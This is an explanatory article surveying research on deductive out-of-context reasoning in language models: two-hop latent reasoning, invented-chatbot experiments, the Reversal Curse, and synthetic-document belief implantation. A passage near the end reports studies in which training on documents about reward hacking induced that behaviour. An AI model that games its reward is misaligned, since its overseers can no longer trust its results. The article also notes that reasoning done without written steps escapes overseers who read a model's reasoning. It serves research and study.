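# Deductive out-of-context reasoning in language models and how it scales with model size

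## What is deductive out-of-context reasoning?

In deductive out-of-context reasoning, a language model draws a logical conclusion from statements it saw only in training, with none of the intermediate steps written in its prompt or output. Suppose a model has learned from one document that Russ's spouse is Hay, and from another that Hay's birthplace is a town named Showing. Someone then asks the model which city Russ's spouse was born in and tells it to answer immediately. If it answers "Showing" by combining the two documents, it has reasoned out of context. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from establishing how the model reached its answer, since it can get the right answer in several other ways. The subject is of interest partly because people can oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes down, and out-of-context reasoning isn't written down.

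### How a model learns and answers

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes how likely each possible next token is. It produces whole answers by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the sequence. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Most of the models people use have billions of them. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model practices predicting an enormous body of text, and its parameters come to store much of the information in that text, such as who sang which song. Finetuning is further training on a much smaller set of texts. Experimenters use it to teach a model synthetic facts, which are facts they have made up. Natural facts are facts about the real world that the model learned in pretraining.

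Most language models are transformers, which are networks with a stack of layers. To produce each token, the model runs the text in its context window (the prompt and whatever it has already written in reply) through every layer once, in order. This is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, one forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. With chain of thought, the model gets around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, so that later forward passes can use them as input. Latent reasoning happens inside the network, without written steps.

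### One inference, two places for its premises

Owain Evans, in *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, a set of slides, explains the idea with the simplest rule of logic, modus ponens, which takes "A implies B" and "A" and yields B. The same inference can come in two forms:

| | In context | Out of context |
|---|---|---|
| "A implies B" | in the prompt | in one training document |
| "A" | in the prompt | in a separate training document |
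| What the prompt contains | both premises and the question "Is B true?" | only the question "Is B true?" |
| Chain of thought | allowed | not allowed |
| Right answer | yes | yes |

The accompanying talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2023), gives the example of a video game in which a character who sits on a red box gets 15 points. One training document would state that rule, and another would report that a certain character has sat on the box. The question is then whether that character got the points.

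Drawing a conclusion from two premises is close to trivial when both are in the prompt. When they aren't, the model has to retrieve the right two statements from everything it has learned, and the question may contain very few clues about which ones it needs. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, illustrate this with safety tests. If a prompt labeled its examples as an alignment test from a named paper, the model could use the name to recall the paper. A model given only a test question must first infer which test it is facing.

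The talk describes two ways a model might combine premises, which can occur together. The model might retrieve the premises one after another inside its forward passes when asked a question. Or training might already have combined them, so that the parameters store the conclusion as something like a separate fact, which the model can retrieve in one step. The second route would matter most for long arguments, because a model is very unlikely to retrieve a hundred premises in sequence without writing anything down. To test for deduction by either route, the talk proposes training one model on A–B, B–C and A–C, and a second on only A–B and B–C. If the second model has deduced A–C, its answers and internal representations for A–C should be similar to the first model's.

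### Two definitions that do not quite match

The phrase "out-of-context" comes from earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but Berglund and colleagues first defined out-of-context reasoning. Their abstract describes it as the ability to recall facts from training and use them at test time, despite these facts "not being directly related ...". The body of the paper gives a more formal definition of what it calls "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning". Let x be a prompt and d a training document, connected in a way that a reader could see only by understanding both. A model M reasons in this way if, without chain of thought, d influences its output M(x), which means roughly that M would have answered differently had it never trained on d or on another document with the same information.

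This definition is loose, as the researchers who proposed it acknowledge. They do not rigorously define "sophisticated semantic understanding", and they grant that nearly all reasoning by language models fits the definition to some degree, since all of it draws on something outside the prompt.

In the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) defines out-of-context reasoning in terms of the reasoning instead of the facts. Under this definition, it occurs whenever a model "reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning" and that reasoning is absent from the context window. The reasoning may have happened in the forward pass or during training.

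The two definitions differ in which cases they cover. The primer counts it as out-of-context reasoning when a model answers 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) without writing out intermediate steps. The 2023 definition hardly applies to this case, because every number is in the prompt and the model doesn't need to recall a particular training document. Conversely, a model that recalls one learned instruction and follows it satisfies the 2023 definition, which Berglund and colleagues devised for experiments of this kind with fictitious chatbots. Under the primer's wording, it is debatable whether following an instruction is "non-trivial".

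The primer notes that other definitions exist, and these tend to be closer to the older one. *DiscoLoop* (2026), a paper on a new network design, describes answering a question when key information is missing from the context but was present in training. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) explicitly requires what the others leave implicit, that the conclusion be new knowledge, absent from the training data. For deduction from learned facts, it makes sense to require both that the information comes from training and that neither it nor the reasoning steps appear in the context window, which excludes the arithmetic.

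### Deduction, induction and abduction

In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses this guarantee to distinguish deduction from induction and abduction, whose conclusions go beyond the premises and can be false even when every premise is true. Induction relies only on observed frequencies, while abduction appeals, explicitly or implicitly, to what would best explain the evidence.

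The simplest case of deductive out-of-context reasoning is in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where the model is trained on axioms such as a < b and b < c and then has to judge whether a < c without the axioms in its prompt.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues define inductive out-of-context reasoning as inferring hidden information from evidence scattered across training documents. In one example from Evans's primer, a model trains on financial decisions in which it always picks the risky option, but the word "risk" never appears in the data. When asked about itself afterwards, the model describes itself as "risk-loving". That description reflects a pattern across many training documents and does not follow from any two of them.

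Abduction reverses modus ponens, inferring A from "A implies B" and "B". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) gives the example of a wet lawn, from which one might infer rain. If the day is dry and there is a sprinkler on the grass, the sprinkler is a better hypothesis. In the paper's experiments, a model that had learned only descriptions of how various chatbots behave had to name a chatbot from samples of its replies.

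The sprinkler example shows why success at one kind of inference is weak evidence of success at another. New information can overturn an abductive or inductive conclusion, but no added premise can stop a < c from following from a < b and b < c. The premises of a deductive question therefore settle its answer, so an experimenter can mark it without judging what is plausible. A model with a vague sense of which things tend to go together may do passably at abduction and induction, but deduction usually requires the exact premises.

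### Hops and the bridge entity

Much of the research on deduction from learned facts uses questions that chain one fact to another. A hop is one lookup of a learned fact. In a two-hop question, the model needs the result of the first lookup to make the second.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, supply a convenient notation. Call the three entities in the chain e1, e2 and e3. A relation r1 leads from the first to the second, and r2 from the second to the third:

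r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, therefore r2(r1(e1)) = e3.

In Yang and colleagues' example, e1 is the song "Superstition", r1 is "singer of", e2 is Stevie Wonder, r2 is "mother of" and e3 is Lula. The prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which doesn't name Stevie Wonder. He is the bridge entity, the unnamed middle item that connects the two facts. Yang and colleagues explicitly present the inference as a deduction from two premises. The deduction requires each relation to point to a single thing, so they use only facts where the object is the only one or by far the best known. A person has one mother, for example, but "a song by Stevie Wonder" could be any of his songs, which would leave the second lookup without a definite starting point.

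The opening example has the same form. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented characters and grouped them into triplets, one of which is Russ, Hay and Showing, with Hay as the bridge. They asked the model four questions about each triplet. Two are one-hop questions, which ask who Russ is married to and in which city Hay was born. The other two both ask where Russ's spouse was born, but one lets the model reason step by step and the other tells it to give only the answer. Only the last question tests latent reasoning, and the other three are needed to interpret its result.

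### What a two-hop score measures

A model that has never learned who sang "Superstition" will fail the two-hop question however good it is at combining facts. To separate knowing from combining, one can use an approximation:

two-hop accuracy ≈ P(first fact known) × P(second fact known) × composition rate

"Known" here means only that the model answers the corresponding one-hop question correctly. The composition rate is the share of two-hop questions the model answers correctly among those for which both facts are known. If 90% of the first facts and 80% of the second are known, and the model answers 36% of the two-hop questions correctly, the composition rate is 0.36 / (0.9 × 0.8), or 50%.

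There is good reason to expect a composition rate below 100%. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some transformers get both single facts right but still fail systematically on some kinds of two-hop question. Press and colleagues earlier measured this shortfall as the "compositionality gap", the share of questions on which a model fails to combine the two facts, out of those where it knows both. The composition rate is one minus that gap.

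Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that recalling the first fact is independent of recalling the second, which is usually false. Models recall more about famous people than about obscure ones, so they tend to recall both facts in a chain or neither, and the product understates how often they recall both. The error is small in the example above, where the model recalls both facts for at most 80% of questions, which would lower the composition rate only from 50% to 45%. It can be much larger for a model that recalls few facts. Suppose a model recalls the first fact for 30% of questions, recalls the second for 30%, and answers 6% of the two-hop questions correctly. Assuming independence gives a composition rate of 67%, but if the model recalls both facts for the same 30% of questions, the true rate is 20%. The formula also counts correct answers as composition when the model lacks a fact,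 which raises the estimate further.

It is safer to ask the model both one-hop questions for every chain, keep the chains where it answers both correctly, and count how often it also answers the two-hop question correctly. This doesn't assume independence. The formula is still useful for showing how raw accuracy can mislead when comparing models. If two models both have a composition rate of 50%, but one knows half the facts of each kind and the other knows 90%, their two-hop accuracies will be about 12% and 40%, even though they are equally good at combining the facts they know.

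### False successes and false failures

Balesni and colleagues warn of "spurious successes" and "spurious failures". The more familiar problem is spurious success, where a model may have memorised the answer because a page in its pretraining data states the combined fact outright. Searching a pretraining corpus for every such page is hard. Evans concedes that "often we do not know for sure" whether an answer comes from reasoning or memory, and looks for questions that nobody is likely to have written down, such as who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

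A shortcut is a subtler case, in which the model remembers a link that skips the deduction, typically one between e1 and e3. For example, the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model asked for the host country could answer correctly from her nationality, without working out that she was born in 1984.

A model can also answer correctly by guessing, which works about half the time on yes-or-no questions and nearly as often on questions with a handful of common answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, chose question templates with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also tried to exclude questions in which one of the hops is trivial. For example, the phrase "17th US president" appears with Andrew Johnson so often that a model may treat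 it as another name for him, and a question about the 17th president's birthday then requires only one lookup. Finally, some commercial models do not let users switch off chain of thought, and Greenblatt allows for a small chance that one of them reasoned at length without the service returning the text.

Synthetic facts avoid several of these problems, since no page on the internet mentions Russ and Hay. But finetuning a model for a few rounds on invented sentences differs from how it picks up natural facts, and Balesni and colleagues caution that failures in such experiments may result from this artificial setup.

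The most common cause of a false failure is a missing fact. The model may never have learned one of the two premises, or may have learned it in a form that it doesn't recall when asked the question. The other three questions about each triplet help rule this out. A model that answers both one-hop questions correctly knows the facts. If it can also name the birthplace of Russ's spouse when allowed to write out the steps, it understands the question and can combine the facts in writing. If it still fails when it has to answer immediately, the problem is probably the latent step rather than missing knowledge. Scoring can also produce false failures. For example, Greenblatt marked a reply wrong if it included any visible reasoning, even when the answer was correct.

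## Can a model act on a statement it has only read in training?

Deduction can combine a fact learned in training with one given in the prompt. Suppose a model has read in training that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and a prompt then asks for Pangolin's reply to a question about the weather. The learned fact and the prompt together imply that the reply should be in German. The model has to write German, not just repeat the learned sentence, even though it has never seen an example of Pangolin answering that way.

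Models can sometimes act on a statement they have only read in training. Their success depends heavily on how the training text presents the statement and on whether other training examples conflict with it.

### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with a rule of behavior such as replying in German, and finetuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of them. The training text contained no examples of these chatbots responding to inputs. Each test prompt named a chatbot and gave an input such as "What's the weather like?" without mentioning any part of the rule, and the model wrote the reply. The researchers tried 100 inputs per chatbot and averaged the accuracy across all seven.

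In Experiment 1a, the training set held 300 identical copies of each description. Berglund and colleagues finetuned the model on this set for up to five passes, in case it needed the repetition, but one pass worked better than five. The model scored at most 6%, against 2% for GPT-3 without finetuning. The researchers attribute this difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

Experiment 1b replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, which ChatGPT wrote in varied styles ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"). The researchers checked by hand that none included an example of the behavior. Accuracy rose to 17%. Each chatbot had the same number of documents as before, so the improvement came from the varied wording.

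The researchers also added what they call auxiliary demonstrations. They described three more chatbots, which they never tested, and included 50 examples of each one following its rule. One of the three answers in French, for instance, so its examples show French replies. A model could learn from these examples that a chatbot's description predicts its behavior, and apply this to the seven chatbots for which it has only descriptions. With both paraphrases and demonstrations, GPT-3-175B averaged about 37% on the standard test prompt. With demonstrations alone, accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model. Berglund and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is necessary and sufficient for out-of-context reasoning in their setup. That conclusion is fair if "sufficient" means enough to raise accuracy above 2%.

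Each demonstration includes a line of written thought in which the chatbot states its name and its rule before replying. A model might have learned from this to recite the rule first, which would be chain of thought and could have spoiled the test. The researchers read ten replies per task to their standard prompt and found none that recited the rule.

The average hides very uneven results. These are the scores of GPT-3-175B with both paraphrases and demonstrations:

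| Chatbot | Rule in the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | reply to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | give the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | give a country's international calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | extract the name from the input | 10% |
| Narwhal | give the sentiment of the input | 10% |
| Pangolin | answer in German | 0% |
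| Albatross | answer incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's task requires little deduction, since the description contains the whole reply. The other six tasks average about 25%. A model that reproduced Quokka's phrase perfectly and failed everything else would score 14%, so most of the 17% that the model reached without demonstrations could in principle come from Quokka alone. Raccoon and Aardvark are better evidence of deduction. No description contains the calling code of any particular country, so the model had to combine the rule from the description with information it had learned earlier.

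Pangolin, the paper's main example, failed completely here. The prompt seems to be part of the reason, because GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with a different prompt format, even though that experiment was harder and referred to Pangolin only indirectly. Overall accuracy also varied with the format, and fell to 19% when the prompt was written as Python code.

### Reciting a rule and following it

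A model might fail to act as Aardvark because it never learned Aardvark's description. To check, Berglund and colleagues asked the finetuned models to recall each chatbot's description, using 50 prompts kept out of training. With enough training data, even the smallest GPT-3 model recalled the descriptions about as well as possible. But it could report that Aardvark gives calling codes and still fail to give one as Aardvark. It scored 0% on five of the seven tasks that required it to act on the descriptions.

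Acting on a rule requires more of a model than answering a question about it. A question about Aardvark's behavior shows what information is needed, but a prompt containing only the name "Aardvark" and the name of a country doesn't. The model has to recall the rule without being asked about it and apply it to the text it is about to write. It also needs the relevant skill or knowledge, so a model that hasn't learned Zimbabwe's calling code will fail however well it has learned the rule.

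To estimate how much of the failure comes from missing skills, the researchers put the task description directly in the prompt. Accuracy was consistently higher that way, so missing skills explain only part of the shortfall. Narwhal's score suggests the same. The task has only two labels, positive and negative, so a model that understood it but couldn't judge sentiment would be right about half the time. GPT-3-175B was right 10% of the time, so it probably wasn't giving a label in most cases. Larger models did better at acting on descriptions.

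### Why rewording helps

Berglund and colleagues leave open why paraphrases make such a difference. They tried paraphrases to mimic pretraining data, which tends to state the same fact many times in different words.

A likely explanation is that training rewards whatever improves prediction. A model that sees one sentence 300 times can predict it perfectly by memorizing the sequence of words, but this may not help much when a prompt begins differently. If the model sees 300 different sentences that all connect Pangolin with German, no single memorized sequence will predict them all, but storing that connection helps with each one.

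Word order may be part of the reason that training on paraphrases helps. In experiments, a model finetuned on a sentence of the form "this person was the mayor of that town" did not become more likely to produce the person's name when a prompt began with the town and the office. The model had learned the link in only one direction. The paraphrase "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the behavior before the name, so a set of paraphrases with both word orders can teach the link both ways.

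Berglund and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on training the model only on text about chatbots. They mixed in ordinary web text, and accuracy fell only modestly even when web text made up 80% of the data. This mix is still very different from pretraining data, in which any one fact is a tiny fraction of the whole.

Later work suggests that variety of content helps as well as variety of wording. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, finetuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact. The documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true. Models generalized better from this mixture than from paraphrases of a single background text.

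### When the examples disagree with the statement

Nothing in the chatbot experiments contradicted the descriptions. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested descriptions that conflicted with examples. They finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses to give advice about ailing body parts. They left some body parts and objects out of these conversations and instead wrote descriptions of how assistants should handle questions about them, with 200 wordings for each rule. Some descriptions contradicted the pattern in the conversations. For example, the training data might include a statement that AI assistants should answer questions about knees, even though every conversation about a body part ended in a refusal.

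Meinke and Evans didn't count correct answers. They compared a model trained on conversations and descriptions with one trained on conversations alone, and measured how far the descriptions moved the odds of giving advice:

effect = s × [log(p(advice) / p(refusal)) with descriptions − log(p(advice) / p(refusal)) without them]

Here s is +1 if the description calls for advice and −1 if it calls for refusal, so a positive effect is a shift toward the described behavior. As a shortcut, the researchers used the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" or with "Sorry". This measure can detect an influence far too weak to change what the model writes.

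The average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so a shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8. This would raise a 1% chance of giving advice to just under 2%. The paper gives 3%, but that would take a shift of about 1.1 nats. Meinke and Evans call the effect very weak and of little practical consequence by itself.

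The second task, which allowed a closer look at the cause, trained models to write short profiles of teachers. In the training profiles, teachers were mostly men in European countries and mostly women in African ones, or the reverse. Descriptions of a few held-out countries went against the regional pattern, for example by presenting nearly all Italian teachers as women. These descriptions had a small average effect on GPT-3-175B, 0.52 nats, which would raise a 20% chance of a female teacher to about 30%. If a model acted fully on the description, the chance would be near 90%. The effect on Llama-2 7B was much larger, at 1.46 nats, enough to raise 20% to about 52%. Across the GPT-3 family, the effect grew surprisingly little with size.

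A skeptic could say that no reasoning took place. If "Italy" and "female" often appear together in training, a model may produce "female" after "Italy" by association. Meinke and Evans guarded against this in the basic design by phrasing about half the descriptions negatively, along the lines of "there are scarcely any male teachers in Italy". The words "male" and "female" therefore appeared about equally often with each country. They also ran several variants that broke the link between keywords:

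| Variant | GPT-3-175B (nats) | Llama-2 7B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Test prompt names the capital city instead of the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Descriptions name only large cities, test prompt names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Descriptions use "men" and "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profile gives the teacher's name before the gender | not run | 0.87 |

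The effect shrank in every variant but stayed positive, and nearly all the results across all the models tested were statistically significant. Matching exact words can't explain this. A looser association between related ideas could still explain it, since "women" and "female" are close in meaning. But if a model ignored negation, the positive and negative descriptions would roughly cancel out, so the models' responses must have depended to some extent on what the sentences meant.

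Some of these inferences are only loosely deductive. If almost all teachers in Italy are women, a given teacher there is likely, but not certain, to be a woman. The researchers also acknowledge that a country's figures don't logically follow from those of its cities.

A third task, on weather reports, gave a similar result. Descriptions of particular months as sunny or rainy shifted GPT-3-175B's predictions by 0.34 nats, equivalent to a probability rising from 20% to 26%. In one version, the weather alternated between even and odd years. The models learned the alternation, but descriptions of particular years had no measurable effect (−0.01 nats, over only four runs). Meinke and Evans found this surprising and offer no explanation.

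### Did the models already know how?

All these results date from 2023 and come from models that are now several generations old (GPT-3 is from 2020). The tasks were also familiar to the models, a weakness that Berglund and colleagues point out in their own work. GPT-3-175B had seen a great deal of German and many antonyms in pretraining, so finetuning only had to attach a new name to a skill the model already had.

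Going from "this is Raccoon" to "so give the antonym" is an inference whether or not antonyms are new to the model, so this objection doesn't show that the models failed to deduce anything. But it limits how far the result extends, because a model that can select a known behavior by name may be unable to construct an unfamiliar one from a description.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this on newer models in *Programming by Backprop*. They generated short Python functions at random from loops, conditions and arithmetic, so no model could have seen them before. The model had to work out a function's result for a given input after seeing only that function's source code in training. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored zero before training and little better after training on the source code alone. It reached 37% when it first trained on other functions, with both their code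 and worked examples of running them, and then on the code of the test functions.

The first stage teaches the model how descriptions relate to behavior in general, as the auxiliary demonstrations did for the chatbots. Varied wording was essential here too, in the prompts that introduced each piece of code. After the first stage, a single function's source code was as useful to the model as up to 100 examples of the function in use.

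The 37% shouldn't be taken as a measure of latent reasoning, because Cook and colleagues tested models both with and without written intermediate steps, and direct answers were less accurate. Their experiment with artificial grammars is a better test of it. The models read the formal rules of 100 invented grammars, with no example sentences, and then had to write valid sentences straight away, without intermediate steps. After both stages of training, their sentences were valid far more often than random word sequences, but after either stage alone they were valid about as often as random ones. Subjects, verbs and objects were already familiar to the models, but the particular combinations of rules were new, so familiarity can't account for the whole ability. Putting the instructions in the prompt still worked more reliably than training on them.

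### Newer models and longer descriptions

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 train models on collections of documents and test whether the content affects what the models do elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 false facts, including that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or roughly estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The model used most of these facts consistently in practical tasks, and they also influenced its estimates of quantities several logical steps away.

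That is a much stronger effect than anything from 2023, but it is weaker evidence of deduction than it looks. The researchers generated their documents from a text that described both the false fact and its potential implications, so a model may have read some of the conclusions it later gave. It could also write out its reasoning in many of the tests. The study does show that a model can apply a learned statement to a task that never mentions it.

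Whether a fact learned in training held up under questioning depended on how plausible it was. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. More believable facts held up, and *Believe It or Not* found that they did so better than the same facts placed in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found that beliefs from document training resist pushback better than beliefs from a prompt.

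Training a model on documents about AI systems can change its behavior as well as its beliefs. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Training on documents that discussed reward hacking by Anthropic's model Claude, without demonstrating it, could make the behavior either more or less common. Imran and colleagues found that descriptions of a behavior can make it easier to train. They gradually trained GPT-4o to use words that begin with vowels. A copy that had already been trained on descriptions of a chatbot with this habit needed four rounds to reach the level that an ordinary copy reached in seven. The smaller GPT-4o mini did not benefit from the descriptions.

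*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trained models first on documents about a character and then on examples of one of its behaviors. The models could then show another of the character's behaviors that was in none of the examples, even when the prompt didn't name the character.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of description against demonstration. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and finetuning. The researchers midtrained models of up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens of text. In the main experiment, the text described a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. One of its rules disqualifies crews that have already made three voyages that week. Finetuning examples then demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the researchers measured how well the models followed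 the other two.

The 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had never read the charter. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its copy. These modest gains came partly from worked examples of the clauses in the midtraining documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced those examples with an equal amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. In a separate experiment with an invented version of Python, models became less likely to use the undemonstrated rules as finetuning went on.

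Conflicting examples weakened the charter's influence more. Baines and colleagues finetuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When the two later gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%, even though the midtraining on the charter had used 190 million tokens. Most conditions had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop of this size is unlikely to be chance. It also agrees with Meinke and Evans's finding, on much smaller amounts of text, that examples have more influence than statements. Baines and colleagues cite a similar result in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after models were trained in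 reasoning.

These larger models can also recite a rule without acting on it. After the 164 changed examples, GLM-4.5-Air could still recall the charter's clauses and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before. In another experiment, a Gemma 4 model could write out its reasoning before choosing a crew. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word, though it had seen the text only in midtraining, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or recalled them but didn't apply them.

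## Which simple logical rules do models apply to learned facts?

The symmetry of identity (if A = B, then B = A) is one of the simplest rules of deduction and needs only one premise. For example, if Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. Language models make this inference reliably when the premise is in the prompt, but they almost always fail when they learned the premise in training and in only one word order. Their results on other elementary rules are mixed.

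### The Reversal Curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) named and measured this failure. The researchers, largely the same group that ran the chatbot experiments, used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a description meant to fit only one person, such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'". The training sentences always put the name before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order as the original.

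After finetuning, GPT-3-175B answered new questions about the first two sets:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is partly due to the scoring method, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Picking one of the 30 names at random would score about 3%, so the reversed results are no better than guessing.

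A score of zero does not rule out a weak effect, so the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference, even at the largest size, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

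Nothing else the researchers tried worked either, including other training settings, another family of models and a dataset of 40,000 documents. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-1 models of up to 30 billion parameters on instructions for answering particular questions. The models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time when the question came first ("Answer this question with that answer"), but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). The researchers attributed the lower figure to chance.

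Real facts give a less controlled test. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For each of the 1,573 child–parent pairs this produced, they then asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent. It named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Comparing 79% with 33% understates the gap, because the second question covered only parents GPT-4 had already named, so its accuracy in the first direction was 100% for those pairs.

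OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could explain some of the failures. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same imbalance. The most likely cause is that web pages rarely mention a celebrity's parent first. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-4, so the result is consistent with the Reversal Curse but doesn't prove it. GPT-4's 33% accuracy on the reversed questions doesn't show that it can reverse facts either, since its training data may have included those facts in both orders.

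### Why learning one direction leaves the other untouched

When a model trains on the sentence "A is B", the part of the training loss (its prediction error) that links the two names is

loss = −log P(B | "A is").

Training lowers this loss by making B more likely after A. The model also has to predict A, but only from the text before it, which doesn't include B. The loss doesn't depend on P(A | "B is"), so training doesn't push that probability up. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update changes the model's internal representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the update is "myopic", meaning that it is computed to improve the current prediction, not to help answer later questions.

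In principle, a model could use Bayes' rule to get the reverse probability from the forward one. But it would have to check how strongly every name it knows predicts the description, which is a lot of computation for one forward pass.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer and fixed attention. Given an entity s and a relation r, such as "Alice" and "husband", the network scores the possible answers as

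scores = ½ W z_s + ½ W z_r,

where z_s and z_r are the vectors that represent the entity and the relation, and W is a grid of trained numbers. The grid has a column for each entity in the question and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises Bob's entry in Alice's column. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on Alice's entry in Bob's column. If the training data contain only husbands, all the wives' entries in Bob's column end up equal. The network then gives every wife the same score, and the right answer has no advantage at all. Real models are far more complicated, but the flat probabilities in GPT-3 are what this result would lead one to expect.

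Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual pretraining examples influence the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that matched the order of the question had far more influence than those in the reverse order.

### Even months and lucky majors

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, independently found the same failure. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of which began with the person's name and then gave attributes such as birth date, university and major. They then trained the models to identify half of the people from their attributes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It improved only when the biographies themselves put some attributes before the name. Larger models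 and 50 times as many people made no difference.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested rules that start from the person's name, so word order should not be an obstacle. To decide whether Anya was born in an even month, a model needs to know that she was born in October and that October, the tenth month, is even. The models could recall birth months almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li finetuned them on the even-month question for some people and tested them on others, with the models either answering yes or no immediately or writing out the month first. They did the same with college majors, giving each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score.

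| Task | People used in finetuning | Baseline | Immediate answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is one major than another? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

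Without written steps, the models eventually reached 95% accuracy at classifying months as even or odd, so Allen-Zhu and Li's description of them as failing at even the simplest of these tasks is too strong for this one. But the models needed surprisingly many examples to learn to sort only 12 months into two groups. After 10,000 examples, the model was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

The comparison of majors is a much clearer failure. A model trained on both kinds of answer got 99.6% when it wrote the majors down first and 55.0% when it didn't. It had learned the arbitrary scores and could recall the majors, but could not use the two together when it answered immediately. Even with 2.5 million training examples, immediate answers were barely better than guessing.

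Models could also have difficulty recalling part of a fact. Some gave a person's full date of birth correctly but struggled to give the year alone. In the biographies, the year always came after the month and day, so these models had apparently learned to produce the year only after the other two.

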